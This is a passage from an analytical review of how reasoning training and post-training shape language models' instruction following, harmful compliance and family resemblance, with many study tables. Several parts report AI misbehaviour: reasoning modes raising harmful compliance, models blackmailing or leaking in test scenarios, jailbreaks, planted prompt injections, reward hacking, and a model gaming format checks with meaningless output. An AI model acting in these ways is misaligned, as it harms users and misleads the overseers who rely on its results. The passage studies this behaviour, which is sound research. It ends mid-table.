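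The study compares DeepScaleR, one of its main RL models, with an ordinary Qwen assistant, but DeepScaleR began as a DeepSeek distilled model. Some of the effect listed under RL may therefore come from distillation.

It is similarly unclear whether reasoning training made Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus less safe. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, found that both models did much worse on a test of harmful and disguised requests than models the researchers had trained specifically for safety, so strong reasoning doesn't guarantee safe behavior. But without the same comparison for the original Phi-4, we can't tell whether reasoning training contributed to the weak scores.

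Hu and colleagues also disabled parts important for reasoning in three older Llama models. Accuracy on commonsense questions fell by 31 to 42 percent of its original value, while the share of safe responses changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. If refusals in these models hardly depend on reasoning ability, we shouldn't expect better reasoning alone to improve them.

### What happens when the same model thinks longer?

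Qwen3 models let the user switch thinking on or off, so researchers can compare the two modes without changing the weights. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests, with GPT-4.1 judging the responses.

| Model | Harmful responses, thinking off | Harmful responses, thinking on | Mathematics accuracy, off | Mathematics accuracy, on |
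|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% | 8.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% | 15.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% | 11.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% | 41.7% | 42.1% |

Thinking raised harmful compliance in all four models and tripled it in the 32-billion-parameter one. The increase also appeared in Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose mathematics accuracy hardly changed, so it doesn't seem to occur only when thinking makes a model more capable.

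Yan and colleagues observe that the models, when thinking, often concentrated on completing the task and overlooked the safety problem. A person who sends a harmful request wants an answer to it, so if anything the models paid too much attention to the user and too little to the developer's rules. The result is therefore not evidence that thinking makes a model ignore its users.

For ordinary requests, the evidence is mixed. In Yamin and colleagues' medical study, GPT-5 applied a stated weighting of two kinds of error more reliably at its high reasoning setting than at its minimal one. Fu and colleagues found the opposite with a small distilled model, which they forced to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it would have stopped. The share of constraints it satisfied fell steadily as the number of forced extensions rose from two to eight. But forcing a model to continue past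 its own stopping point differs from letting it reason for as long as it needs.

Unlike the two earlier experiments, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) asked people which model's writing they preferred. Seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model had written which.

GPT-5 used an average of about 7,800 thinking tokens per story at its automatic setting and 11,600 at its high setting. Readers preferred its stories to GPT-4o's 60.0 percent of the time at the automatic setting and 62.9 percent at the high setting. The study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm from the extra thinking, because it could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points between two such comparisons, and this difference was 2.9 points.

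In the same study, readers chose DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, 42.9 percent of the time (95 percent interval, 27 to 58 percent). The intervals for GPT-5 also included 50 percent, so none of the three overall preferences is statistically distinguishable from a tie. The DeepSeek comparison is better evidence about reasoning training because both models were built from the same base model, whereas GPT-5 and GPT-4o probably differ in many undisclosed ways. Even so, R1 and V3 differ in their post-training data and style as well as in their reasoning.

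Readers chose R1's stories as better at provoking emotion 61.4 percent of the time, but they didn't prefer them overall. They also disagreed with each other almost as often as chance would predict, so these averages may hide strong and opposite preferences among individual readers.

The study's clearest result is that LLM judges favored the reasoning models' stories much more than people did. A group of judges preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, while people gave the reasoning models 55.2 percent of their votes. Someone relying on the judges alone would have concluded that reasoning training greatly improves storytelling. For DeepSeek, the judges favored R1 in 95 percent of pairs, even though people leaned towards V3. The judges tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences. This explains some of their preference for GPT-5 but not their preference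 for R1, whose sentences were about as long as V3's.

### Why might reasoning training weaken compliance?

#### The instruction ends up far from the answer

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens between an instruction such as "no jargon, please" and its answer. Fu and colleagues suspect that this distance weakens the instruction's influence. They found that models complied less as their chains of thought grew longer, but problem difficulty could explain this correlation, because harder problems produce longer chains and models also followed fewer constraints on them.

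A more direct test of the idea limited output length during RL. Before this training, a small distilled model satisfied every constraint in 17.1 percent of prompts. After training with a 1,000-token limit, it did so in 19.0 percent of prompts and scored 28.7 percent in mathematics. With an 8,000-token limit, the figures were 14.3 percent and 39.8 percent. The difference in compliance between the two limits is 20 prompts out of 420, so it is suggestive rather than firm.

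Repeating the constraint at the end of the chain of thought had a larger effect. Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8 to 59.3 percent, although its accuracy fell from 70.0 to 63.8 percent. But the share of constraints that Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B satisfied rose by less than one point, and its accuracy fell from 51.9 to 30.0 percent. Qwen3-32B's gain may have come from having the instruction closer to the answer or from being reminded of it. PrefEval's one-sentence reminder had a large effect on models that weren't writing long chains of thought. Repeating the constraint at the start of the chain would help separate the two explanations.

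Length can't fully explain harmful compliance. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on mathematics solutions of similar length but different quality. Five of the eight gave fewer harmful responses than before when trained on the more careful reasoning, but all eight gave more when trained on reasoning that took shortcuts.

#### The training rewards only correct answers

When training rewards only a correct final result, an answer that ignores the user's instructions can receive the same reward as one that follows them. Training can therefore reinforce habits that help with mathematics even if they make the model worse at following instructions. Li and colleagues' conjecture about rigid mathematical methods in PrefDisco is a version of this argument.

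Fu and colleagues' experiment partly supports the idea that rewarding only correctness makes models less compliant, since a small extra reward for format restored most of Qwen2.5-7B's compliance. But SFT, which uses no reward, lowered that model's compliance more than RL alone did. The SFT examples were correct solutions to ordinary mathematics problems, without MathIF's constraints. The problem may therefore be narrow training in general, of which a correctness-only reward is one example.

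#### Preference training is lost or was never there

Reasoning training might overwrite what a model learned from earlier preference training. Kini and colleagues tried to measure this by calculating how far each reasoning model had drifted from the ordinary assistant. Their measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, takes responses *y* that the reasoning model *P* writes to a prompt *x* and asks how much more likely they are under *P* than under the original assistant *Q*:

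*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = average of log [*P*(*y* | *x*) / *Q*(*y* | *x*)]

Drift is 0 when the two models respond identically. On moral questions with neutral instructions, the SFT model scored 410, compared with 27 for the distilled model and 19 for the RL model, and SFT models also made by far the worst moral judgments. On toxicity, similar drift came with very different increases. The distilled and RL models scored 357 and 346, but toxicity rose by 2.6 points with distillation and 13.7 points with RL. The measure adds up differences over every token, so it tends to be larger for models that write more, and Kini and colleagues describe it as diagnostic rather than causal.

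Yan and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on mathematics with worked reasoning raised harmful responses by an average of 5.3 points. In their control experiment, where the models saw the same kind of text but only had to copy parts of it, the average changed by just 0.05 points. This suggests that more training doesn't automatically overwrite what a model learned earlier, and that the reasoning itself, or something that came with it, matters.

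Several of the models in this section, though, had little instruction-following training to overwrite. DeepSeek's distilled Llama started from a base model, and so, apparently, did the models in Fu and colleagues' training experiment. They may follow users less well because nobody trained them to do it, rather than because reasoning training harmed their compliance.

### Does the recipe make the difference?

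Developers who mix other data into reasoning training have reported better results. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal et al., 2025) describes how Microsoft trained Phi-4 on more than 1.4 million prompts paired with reasoning and answers from OpenAI's o3-mini. Most of the data covered science, mathematics and code, but it also included general questions and examples meant to improve safety. Microsoft then used a short RL phase on about 6,000 mathematics problems to produce Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

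Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 22 points higher than Phi-4 on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether models follow explicit instructions, and more than 50 points higher on some mathematics tests. Reasoning training therefore does not necessarily weaken instruction following, even when its final phase rewards only mathematics, as this model's did. The model also gained 10 points on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judges chat answers. I would give that gain less weight because LLM judges respond strongly to style, and those in the story-writing study strongly favored reasoning models.

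Qwen3's results suggest the same. Its models followed instructions most often in every size class on MathIF, and their developers had added more general training after the reasoning stages. The 32-billion-parameter version also solved slightly more problems than any other model in the test.

Hu and colleagues' experiments separate the effects of training on written reasoning from those of training on safety examples, although they measure refusals. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 examples, varying whether the examples included written reasoning and whether 4,000 of the general examples were replaced with safety ones. The table shows how often the resulting models gave harmful responses, averaged over many phrasings of the requests.

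| Training examples | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| General only | 33.6% | 16.4% |
| General and safety | 9.2% | 5.4% |

Both changes helped, and in the three other models they tested, adding reasoning also lowered the rate with either set of examples. So training a model to write out its reasoning can make it safer, though the content of that reasoning probably matters. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, and for harmless questions the team prompted it to explain why the question was safe. So even the general examples apparently taught the model to think about safety before answering, which a chain of thought about algebra would not do.

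A similar approach might work for users' instructions. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes training models to reason about which instructions take priority. When the researchers left the chain of thought out of this training, Phi-4-mini-reasoning's score on IFBench, another test of checkable instructions, rose to 45.4 percent. But the outputs included meaningless fragments that met the format requirements without fulfilling the rest of the request. Users would have been worse off with the higher-scoring model, and a program that checks for commas or bullet points can't detect this.

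That is a reason for some caution about IFEval as well, though nothing in Phi-4-reasoning-plus's other results suggests that its answers deteriorated in this way. The larger uncertainty is why training it to reason didn't make it worse at following instructions. Abdin and colleagues credit careful selection of the training examples, but o3-mini's answers may have been good examples of following instructions, and Phi-4 may have started with room to improve. Training the same model again without the general and safety examples would show how much they contributed.

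## Do models from one family behave alike, and why?

On MathIF, Qwen3 models followed more of the user's instructions than any others in every size class. The next Qwen model may not do the same, because models from one family can differ widely. For example, o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released together, were far apart at learning a user's preferences through conversation. Two experiments suggest that when models from one family do behave alike, the resemblance comes largely from the model the developer started with. But the experiments measured cognitive biases and politeness, not how well models fit what users want.

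### What a family can share

Models from one developer can share at least five things, including pretraining data and base weights. If a developer trains a small and a large model separately on the same text, both may pick up similar knowledge and turns of phrase. Models that share base weights, as Olmo 3's Think and Instruct versions do, start with everything the original training run produced, including accidental quirks.

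The other three causes arise in post-training. A developer may reuse preference data, so if the raters liked bullet points, every version will tend to produce them. It may reuse a reward model, along with its errors. It may also train one model on the outputs of another, for example to give a small model the style of a large one. Models from different companies can also come to share habits this way. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on answers from OpenAI's o3-mini, and in some habits it may be closer to o3-mini than to other Phi models.

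Pretraining and post-training are also hard to separate here because a reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. Murthy and colleagues mention concurrent research that traces biases in reward models' values to the pretrained models they were built on. If a developer builds its reward model on its own base model, post-training can reinforce a tendency from pretraining.

### Why resemblance doesn't reveal its cause

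If two versions of a model both give far more detail than users want, they may have learned this from wordy pretraining text or from raters who liked long answers. A developer's models often share both the pretraining text and the raters, so the resemblance fits either explanation. Comparing versions can distinguish the explanations only if the versions share one but not the other. In the table, "recipe" means the data, rewards and methods of post-training.

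| What the two versions share | Prediction if pretraining decides | Prediction if post-training decides |
|---|---|---|
| Base and recipe | Similar | Similar |
| Base only | Similar | Different |
| Recipe only | Different | Similar |

To measure both influences, researchers need to try each recipe on each base. Here are invented alignment scores for such an experiment.

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
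| Base A | 70 | 66 |
| Base B | 50 | 46 |

Changing the base moves the score by 20 points, and changing the recipe moves it by 4. But if one company sells base A with recipe 1 and another sells base B with recipe 2, the public sees only a 24-point gap and can't tell how much of it comes from each factor. A recipe may also suit one base and not another. If recipe 1 scored 4 points higher than recipe 2 on base A but 16 points lower on base B, the effect of each factor would depend on the other.

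The answer also depends on which base models and post-training recipes the researchers choose. If the preference datasets are nearly identical, or the base models are very different, the base model will seem to matter more. A finding that pretraining matters more than post-training may not hold beyond the range of models and data in the experiment.

### Experiments that swap the parts

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses this kind of swap, exchanging fine-tuning data between base models, to trace the origins of cognitive biases. A cognitive bias is a systematic inconsistency in judgment, such as preferring a treatment with 90 percent survival to one with 10 percent mortality. The paper also considers random differences between training runs.

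Itzhak and colleagues listed each model's scores on various biases and looked at which models had similar lists. For example, one model might score 0.6 and 0.1 on two biases. A second model with the same base but different fine-tuning data might score 0.5 and 0.2, and a third with the first model's fine-tuning data but a different base might score 0.1 and 0.7. The first model would then resemble the second, which shares its base, more than the third. The researchers concluded that pretraining is the main cause of these biases, and that training randomness adds a small amount of variation.

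It is uncertain how much of this carries over to preferences. Developers rarely design fine-tuning data to remove framing effects, so we might expect a bias from pretraining to survive, but they do design it to change how a model treats users. The result therefore seems most relevant to habits that nobody is trying to train, such as a default level of bluntness, and less relevant to asking questions or following requests like "no jargon, please." The study also concerned instruction fine-tuning, and preference optimization might change a model's habits more.

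Murthy and colleagues' study of politeness includes preference optimization. Its test presents a social situation, such as a baker asking how her cake tasted, and gives the speaker's real opinion as one to five stars. The language model then picks one of eight phrases, which are four descriptive words and their negations. The mathematical model behind the study assumes that a speaker values each phrase *u* according to

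*U*(*u*) = *ω*_inf × information + *ω*_soc × kindness + *ω*_pre × self-presentation

and chooses phrases with a higher *U* more often. Information is the logarithm of the probability that a listener would infer the true rating from the phrase. Kindness is the rating that the listener would infer on average. Self-presentation depends on a further number, *φ*, which describes how the speaker wants to come across, from entirely kind (0) to entirely informative (1).

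Illustrative numbers, which leave out self-presentation, show how the weights affect the speaker's choice. The cake deserves one star. On hearing "terrible", a listener infers one star with probability 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars on average. On hearing "not amazing", the listener infers one star with probability 0.3 and expects 2.3 stars on average. With weights of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness, "terrible" scores 0.20 and "not amazing" scores −0.15, so the speaker will usually be blunt. With the weights reversed, the scores are 0.77 and 1.25, so the speaker will usually be tactful. The researchers count how often a language model picks each phrase and estimate the weights that best explain the counts.

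They applied this to every combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets and two training methods, for a total of eight training runs. UltraFeedback consists of judgments by an AI model and emphasizes instruction following and truthfulness, while HH-RLHF consists of human judgments and emphasizes helpfulness and harmlessness. The training methods were DPO and PPO. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF.

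Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did, and less to self-presentation, with either dataset and either method. UltraFeedback led to more weight on information and HH-RLHF to more weight on kindness, but training both models on the same dataset didn't make their profiles converge. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training, so the gap probably wasn't just a result of ending training too early. Murthy and colleagues tentatively conclude that the base model and its pretraining data may have an outsized influence compared with the preference dataset or the training method.

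With PPO, however, *φ* ended up near 0.7 in all four combinations of model and dataset. With DPO, it rose to almost 1 for Qwen and stayed more balanced for Llama. On this measure, the training method determined whether the difference between the starting models persisted.

The larger problem is that neither starting model was a base model in the sense used here. Their developers had already post-trained both, as "Instruct" in their names indicates. Qwen's greater weight on information could come from Alibaba's pretraining text or from its instruction data. The experiment shows that the starting model's influence lasts through a fairly short round of further training, but not that this influence comes from pretraining. The researchers point out that an early fine-tuning stage on the preferred responses may also have reduced the differences between the starting models. And two starting models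 are too few to show how large the differences between families usually are.

### How alike are siblings in practice?

Models from one family can score very similarly on one test and very differently on another. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several safety benchmarks on the same models. Two of the benchmarks test how models behave when they can use tools. InjecAgent tests whether the model resists instructions an attacker has planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks for its user. Eighteen models had valid results on these two tests and a third. The table shows the lowest and highest scores for each of the four developers with more than one of these models. Higher scores are safer.

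| Developer | Models | Resisting planted instructions | Not completing harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.31–0.77 |
| Meta | 3 | 0.31–0.35 | 0.39–0.89 |
| Mistral | 3 | 0.34–0.81 | 0.24–0.35 |
| Amazon | 2 | 0.60–0.88 | 0.75–0.76 |

Models within the OpenAI and Meta families performed similarly at resisting planted instructions, though OpenAI's did well and Meta's did badly. Within both families, results on harmful tasks varied widely. Mistral's and Amazon's models showed the reverse pattern, with similar results on harmful tasks and varied results on planted instructions. Looking at only one of these measures would therefore give a misleading picture of how alike the models in each family are.

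Meta's 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 are widely thought to share a base model. They scored 0.35 and 0.31 on resisting planted instructions, but 0.78 and 0.39 on harmful tasks. If they do share a base, post-training greatly changed how they handle harmful tasks but hardly changed their resistance to planted instructions, so neither explanation in the table of predictions is right for both behaviors. The scores need some care, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and InjecAgent's scores leave out invalid responses, which were common for the Llama models.

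Wang, Han and colleagues also compared developers more formally, using a larger group of up to 41 models from 12 organizations. They tested how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and how well they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. After adjusting for scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, they estimated how much of the remaining variation was associated with the developer. On a scale from 0 (developers don't differ) to 1 (differences between developers account for all of the variation), the effect size was 0.34 for blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for jailbreaks.

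These figures are less impressive than they look because the comparison covered only seven developers and probably about 30 models. If the researchers used the standard version of this measure for ranked data, randomly assigned labels would produce an average of about 0.2. The jailbreak result is well above that, but the other is close to it. The researchers describe the differences as associations and note that the knowledge tests may miss abilities that matter for using tools.

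We would also expect safety to differ between developers, since each company writes its own rules about what to refuse. Preference following may be less consistent within a company. In the PrefDisco results, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had some models that gained a good deal from asking users questions and others that did slightly worse after asking.

Models can get similar scores without behaving alike. When people compared short stories by DeepSeek's two models, or by GPT-5 and GPT-4o, the votes were close to even, but readers can like two very different stories equally. Awuni and colleagues' study of judges provides better evidence that models from the same family write alike. It found that a model can predict text from its own family more easily than text from other families.

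#### Consistency across political questions

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) compares models by how their answers change with the situation, a more demanding test of resemblance than an average score. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already wants. The team gave ten models the materials from four experiments on political opinion, in which people had read about policies such as oil drilling. Some experimental conditions emphasized party loyalty, for instance, and others encouraged an accurate judgment. The study measures whether models imitate people, not whether they satisfy users.

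Each of five families contributed one reasoning model and one ordinary model. If models from the same family behave alike, the conditions that raise one model's support for a policy should also raise the other's. This pattern held consistently only for the Mistral pair.

The "one family in five" result is weaker evidence against family resemblance than it appears, because models were often left out of the analysis. The team excluded a model when more than 10 percent of its answers were missing in any condition. The newer Claude model never gave enough answers in any of the four experiments, so Anthropic's pair couldn't be compared. Mistral's two models both gave enough answers in only one experiment, so the evidence for their consistency comes from that experiment alone. Only OpenAI's pair had usable answers on the policy questions in all four experiments.

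Pate and colleagues found no relation between a model's family and the conditions under which it declined to answer. In an experiment about an energy law, Claude 3 Haiku tended not to answer when the prompt emphasized party loyalty, while Claude 4.5 Haiku tended not to answer when the prompt contained no such motivation.

Perhaps we shouldn't expect the models in these pairs to behave much alike. The two Haiku models have version dates 19 months apart, and in that time a company may replace its base model, its preference data and its policy on political questions. The reasoning models were also trained differently from the ordinary ones. The pairs mainly show that a family name is a poor guide to behavior when nearly everything about how the models were made may have changed.

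#### Does one family's data predict its own siblings best?

Gutierrez and colleagues also studied families, using the method described earlier, which weights each benchmark question so that the weighted scores reproduce a ranking of models by preference. If models in a family succeed and fail in similar ways, weights learned from Llama models should work best for ranking other Llama models.

The researchers fitted weights separately on 64 models from each of five families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Phi), then used them to rank larger Llama or Qwen models. Two target families, three size ranges and four preference scores gave 24 cases. The best training family was the same as the target family in 11 cases (45.8 percent), which they say is not very different from choosing a family at random.

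But choosing at random among five families would give a match only 20 percent of the time, or about five cases in 24. A fairer baseline takes into account that some families provided better training data for every target. Qwen came first in 10 of the 24 cases and Llama in 6. If those wins had nothing to do with the target, we would expect

12 × 6/24 + 12 × 10/24 = 3 + 5 = 8 matches

or 33 percent. So there were three more matches than expected. Most of the excess comes from Llama, whose weights were the best for Llama targets five times out of 12 and for Qwen targets only once. Qwen's weights were the best for Qwen targets six times and for Llama targets four times.

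This is weak evidence of family resemblance, although the researchers saw none. It is weak partly because the 24 cases overlap. A model with 70 billion parameters belongs to all three size ranges, and two of the four preference scores come from the same reward model. The published results also list only the winning family in each case, so some of the margins may have been tiny.

Outside developers fine-tuned many of the models on the leaderboard that supplied the experiment's data, so the Llama models probably share base weights much more than they share a fine-tuning recipe. Any resemblance between them is therefore more likely to come from the base model. But the experiment tested whether question weights transfer, and similar question weights could suit two models that treat users quite differently.

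### Does ability work the same way in every family?

If ability and alignment rise together only because some developers invest in both, ability should predict alignment much less well among models from a single developer. Researchers can check this by calculating the correlation within each family.

Wang, Han and colleagues compared models' safety both across developers and within each developer's models. Among their first 21 models, those with higher knowledge scores were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks, with a rank correlation of −0.45. For the six developers with enough models to analyze separately, the correlations differed in sign and averaged −0.14. For jailbreaks, the average was +0.26. The researchers describe both averages as "near zero", which is only loosely true of the second.

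With so few models, we should expect correlations of mixed sign. When four models are ranked on two unrelated qualities, the correlation between the rankings has a standard deviation of 0.58, so chance could easily produce values of −0.5 or +0.5. Models from one developer may also be too close in ability for any relation to show. The within-developer results therefore don't establish that ability has different effects in different families. They also aren't evidence against models in a family behaving alike, since each developer's models could all be about equally safe whatever their ability.

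The overall correlation also varied, from +0.07 among 19 models that the team added later to −0.16 among all 40. The interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so we can't tell whether the relation weakened or the first estimate was partly due to chance. The correlation between jailbreak resistance and ability rose from 0.08 to 0.34 when models were added, but the interval for that change also includes zero.

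Gutierrez and colleagues report figures on aggregate preference for two families, separately and together. The table shows how well a model's overall benchmark accuracy predicted its rank under each reward model.

| Models ranked | Helpfulness, ArmoRM | Helpfulness, GPT2 | Honesty, ArmoRM | Honesty, DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer Qwen models (2.x) | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Newer Llama models (3.x) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
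| Both families together | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

These correlations are far higher than the 0.04 to 0.20 that the same study found among the largest models, presumably because each group here includes both small and large models. If the reward models scored one family's answers much higher than equally accurate answers from the other, combining the families would usually lower the correlation. In all four columns, the combined correlation was lower than the average of the two families' separate correlations, but only by 0.02 to 0.10. So for equally accurate models from these two families, family seems to make little difference to the scores, at least with these reward models.

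Accuracy predicted GPT2's helpfulness scores better among Llama models (0.51) than among Qwen models (0.32), but ArmoRM's helpfulness scores show almost no such difference. A family can therefore look like an exception to the general pattern under one judge but not another.

Murthy and colleagues' tests of commercial models also suggest that reasoning affects model families somewhat differently. On average, models with a low reasoning budget scored 0.23 higher on *φ* than models without reasoning, so they presented themselves as more informative and less kind. A medium budget made no further difference. The weight on information rose clearly for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not for Google's, and the weight on kindness fell clearly only for Anthropic's.

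Most of these comparisons are between different models rather than the same model with and without reasoning. Google's model without reasoning was Gemini 2.0 Flash and its reasoning model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, while OpenAI's were GPT-4o and o4-mini. For Anthropic, the paper names the model without reasoning as Claude Sonnet 3.7 in one place and Sonnet 3.5 in another. The comparison uses the same model only if Sonnet 3.7 is correct. The differences between families may therefore reflect other changes each company made when it introduced reasoning.

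## What changes when only the post-training changes?

DeepSeek built R1-Zero and R1 on the same base model, and the two solve about the same share of problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition (77.9 and 79.8 percent). On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an LLM judge compares chat answers, R1-Zero scores 24.7 percent and R1 scores 87.6 percent. Post-training alone can therefore produce a large difference in aggregate preference scores between models with similar math scores. DeepSeek also published scores for the intermediate models, which show the stage of training where most of the difference arose.

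### From R1-Zero to R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model post-trained only with reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct answers and a fixed format, and used no example responses or preference judgments. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought.

DeepSeek started again from the base model to train R1, so the model in the second row of the table does not continue R1-Zero's training. DeepSeek also returned to the base model for Dev3, with a new set of examples. Dev2 and R1 each continue the training of the model in the row above.

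| Model | Training at this stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 | 46.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT on thousands of readable, conversational chains of thought | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 | 71.7 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 | 72.0 |
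| R1 Dev3 | SFT on reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with preference rewards near the end | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 83.3 |

The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is the cleanest test of reasoning training. It raised the AIME score by 15 points and AlpacaEval by about 6, while IFEval hardly changed and Arena-Hard fell by about 4. In the last step, AIME rose by less than 2 points, while AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 and Arena-Hard by 16.7. A developer can evidently improve either kind of score without improving the other much.

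Surprisingly, after training on a few thousand examples, Dev1 scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on AlpacaEval, about 40 percent of the gap between R1-Zero and R1, even though it was much worse at mathematics. Some of this gain probably came from fixing a basic defect in R1-Zero, which sometimes switched languages in the middle of an answer.

The final step is harder to interpret because it combined several rewards. DeepSeek added general instructions and preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, but rewarded correct reasoning throughout. The team kept the preference phase short because longer training on the reward model could teach the model to score well without giving better answers, a problem known as reward hacking. We can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from the preference rewards and how much from the new instructions.

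DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, using another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, to pick the better response in each pair with Arena-Hard's own prompt format. R1 was therefore trained to produce responses that a judge much like the benchmark's would prefer, so some of its gain on Arena-Hard may mean little to human users. DeepSeek did guard against position and length bias by having each pair judged four times in random order and keeping the preferred and rejected responses similar in length. Scores on IFEval, which doesn't use a judge, also rose in the last step, but only by about 5 points.

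R1-Zero and R1 also differ in some kinds of reasoning. R1-Zero did better on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1 against 78.8 percent) and on GPQA's science questions, but worse on the coding test LiveCodeBench (50.0 against 65.9). ARC Prize measured nearly identical scores of 14 and 15 percent on its abstract puzzle test, ARC-AGI-1. R1's better coding might explain a little of the 63-point gap on AlpacaEval, but hardly all of it.

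In one ablation, DeepSeek trained a model with and without a reward for keeping to one language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because readers find the result easier to follow. So there can be a trade-off between reasoning and what users like, though it was small in this case. DeepSeek avoided a larger one by applying the helpfulness reward only to the final summary, so the model could backtrack freely in its chain of thought even if a rater would have preferred a direct solution.

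### Qwen3's later stages

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a similar table for Qwen3-32B, which was tested after its reasoning training and again after each of two later, more general stages. These are the model's scores with thinking switched on.

| Test | After reasoning RL | After mixed SFT | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
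| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Keeping to a requested length | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 |

In the SFT stage, the model learned to answer with or without thinking. The model itself generated the examples with thinking, and the examples without it included creative writing, role-play and instruction following. The last stage used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, with three kinds of reward. Programs checked whether answers followed instructions and formats, another Qwen model compared some answers with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the open-ended ones. As with R1, the table shows only the combined effect of these methods, so we can't tell from it how much each one contributed.

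Alignment scores rose while mathematics and coding scores fell slightly. The 2.4-point loss on AIME is less than one problem out of 30. The Qwen team suspects that broader training made the model less specialized, and says it accepted the loss for versatility. The gain on Arena-Hard was much smaller than DeepSeek's, but Qwen3-32B started from a far higher score. The team had already trained it on example responses before its reasoning training, and had removed examples with repetition or inappropriate mixing of languages.

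The finished model can also be compared with thinking on and off, which keeps the training the same. Turning thinking off lowers its AIME score from 81.4 to 31.0 percent, but its Arena-Hard score only from 93.8 to 92.8 and its IFEval score from 85.0 to 83.2. It keeps to a requested length better without thinking, scoring 87.3 against 73.5. Losing most of its mathematical ability thus barely changed how an LLM judge rated its answers. But Arena-Hard scores this high leave little room for a difference, and the last stage trained both modes to please users. A model without that training might depend more on its chain of thought.

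### Three models from one base

The same report allows another comparison, which the Qwen team doesn't point out. DeepSeek made one of its distilled reasoning models from Qwen2.5-32B, which is also the base of Alibaba's assistant Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B is generally understood to have the same base.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Arena-Hard | IFEval | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
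| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 18.8 | 74.5 | 79.5 | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 60.8 | 72.5 | 55.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 82.4 |

DeepSeek's distilled model solved almost four times as many AIME problems as the ordinary assistant, but scored 14 points lower on Arena-Hard and 7 points lower on IFEval. QwQ-32B, which was also trained to reason, scored higher than both on every test in the table. Where researchers have found reasoning models to be worse at giving users what they want, the cause therefore seems to be the particular training recipe rather than reasoning training in general. The Qwen team ran these tests on its own models and a competitor's, but the distilled model's mathematics score suggests that the team tested it fairly.

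### Llama 4 Maverick

People can also rate two versions of one model very differently. In April 2025, an experimental chat version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta described as optimized for conversation, ranked far above the released version on LMArena. Unless Meta discloses the data and rewards used to train both versions, outsiders can't tell which part of the training led voters to prefer the experimental one, or be sure that nothing else differed. Still, the rank of one version can be a poor guide to another version with the same name.

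In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the released version scored highest of five non-thinking models on GPQA and on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test. It was also best at following checkable instructions, with 86.7 percent on IFEval, but came last on both writing tests. A model can therefore follow instructions very well and still write in a way that judges dislike.

### Can training teach a model to find out what the user wants?

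Developers' tables of scores by training stage provide little evidence about preference following, because almost all of their tests give the model a complete request. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B directly on their shopping task and compared the original model with two trained versions on about 300 new conversations that began with a vague request.

| | Original | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
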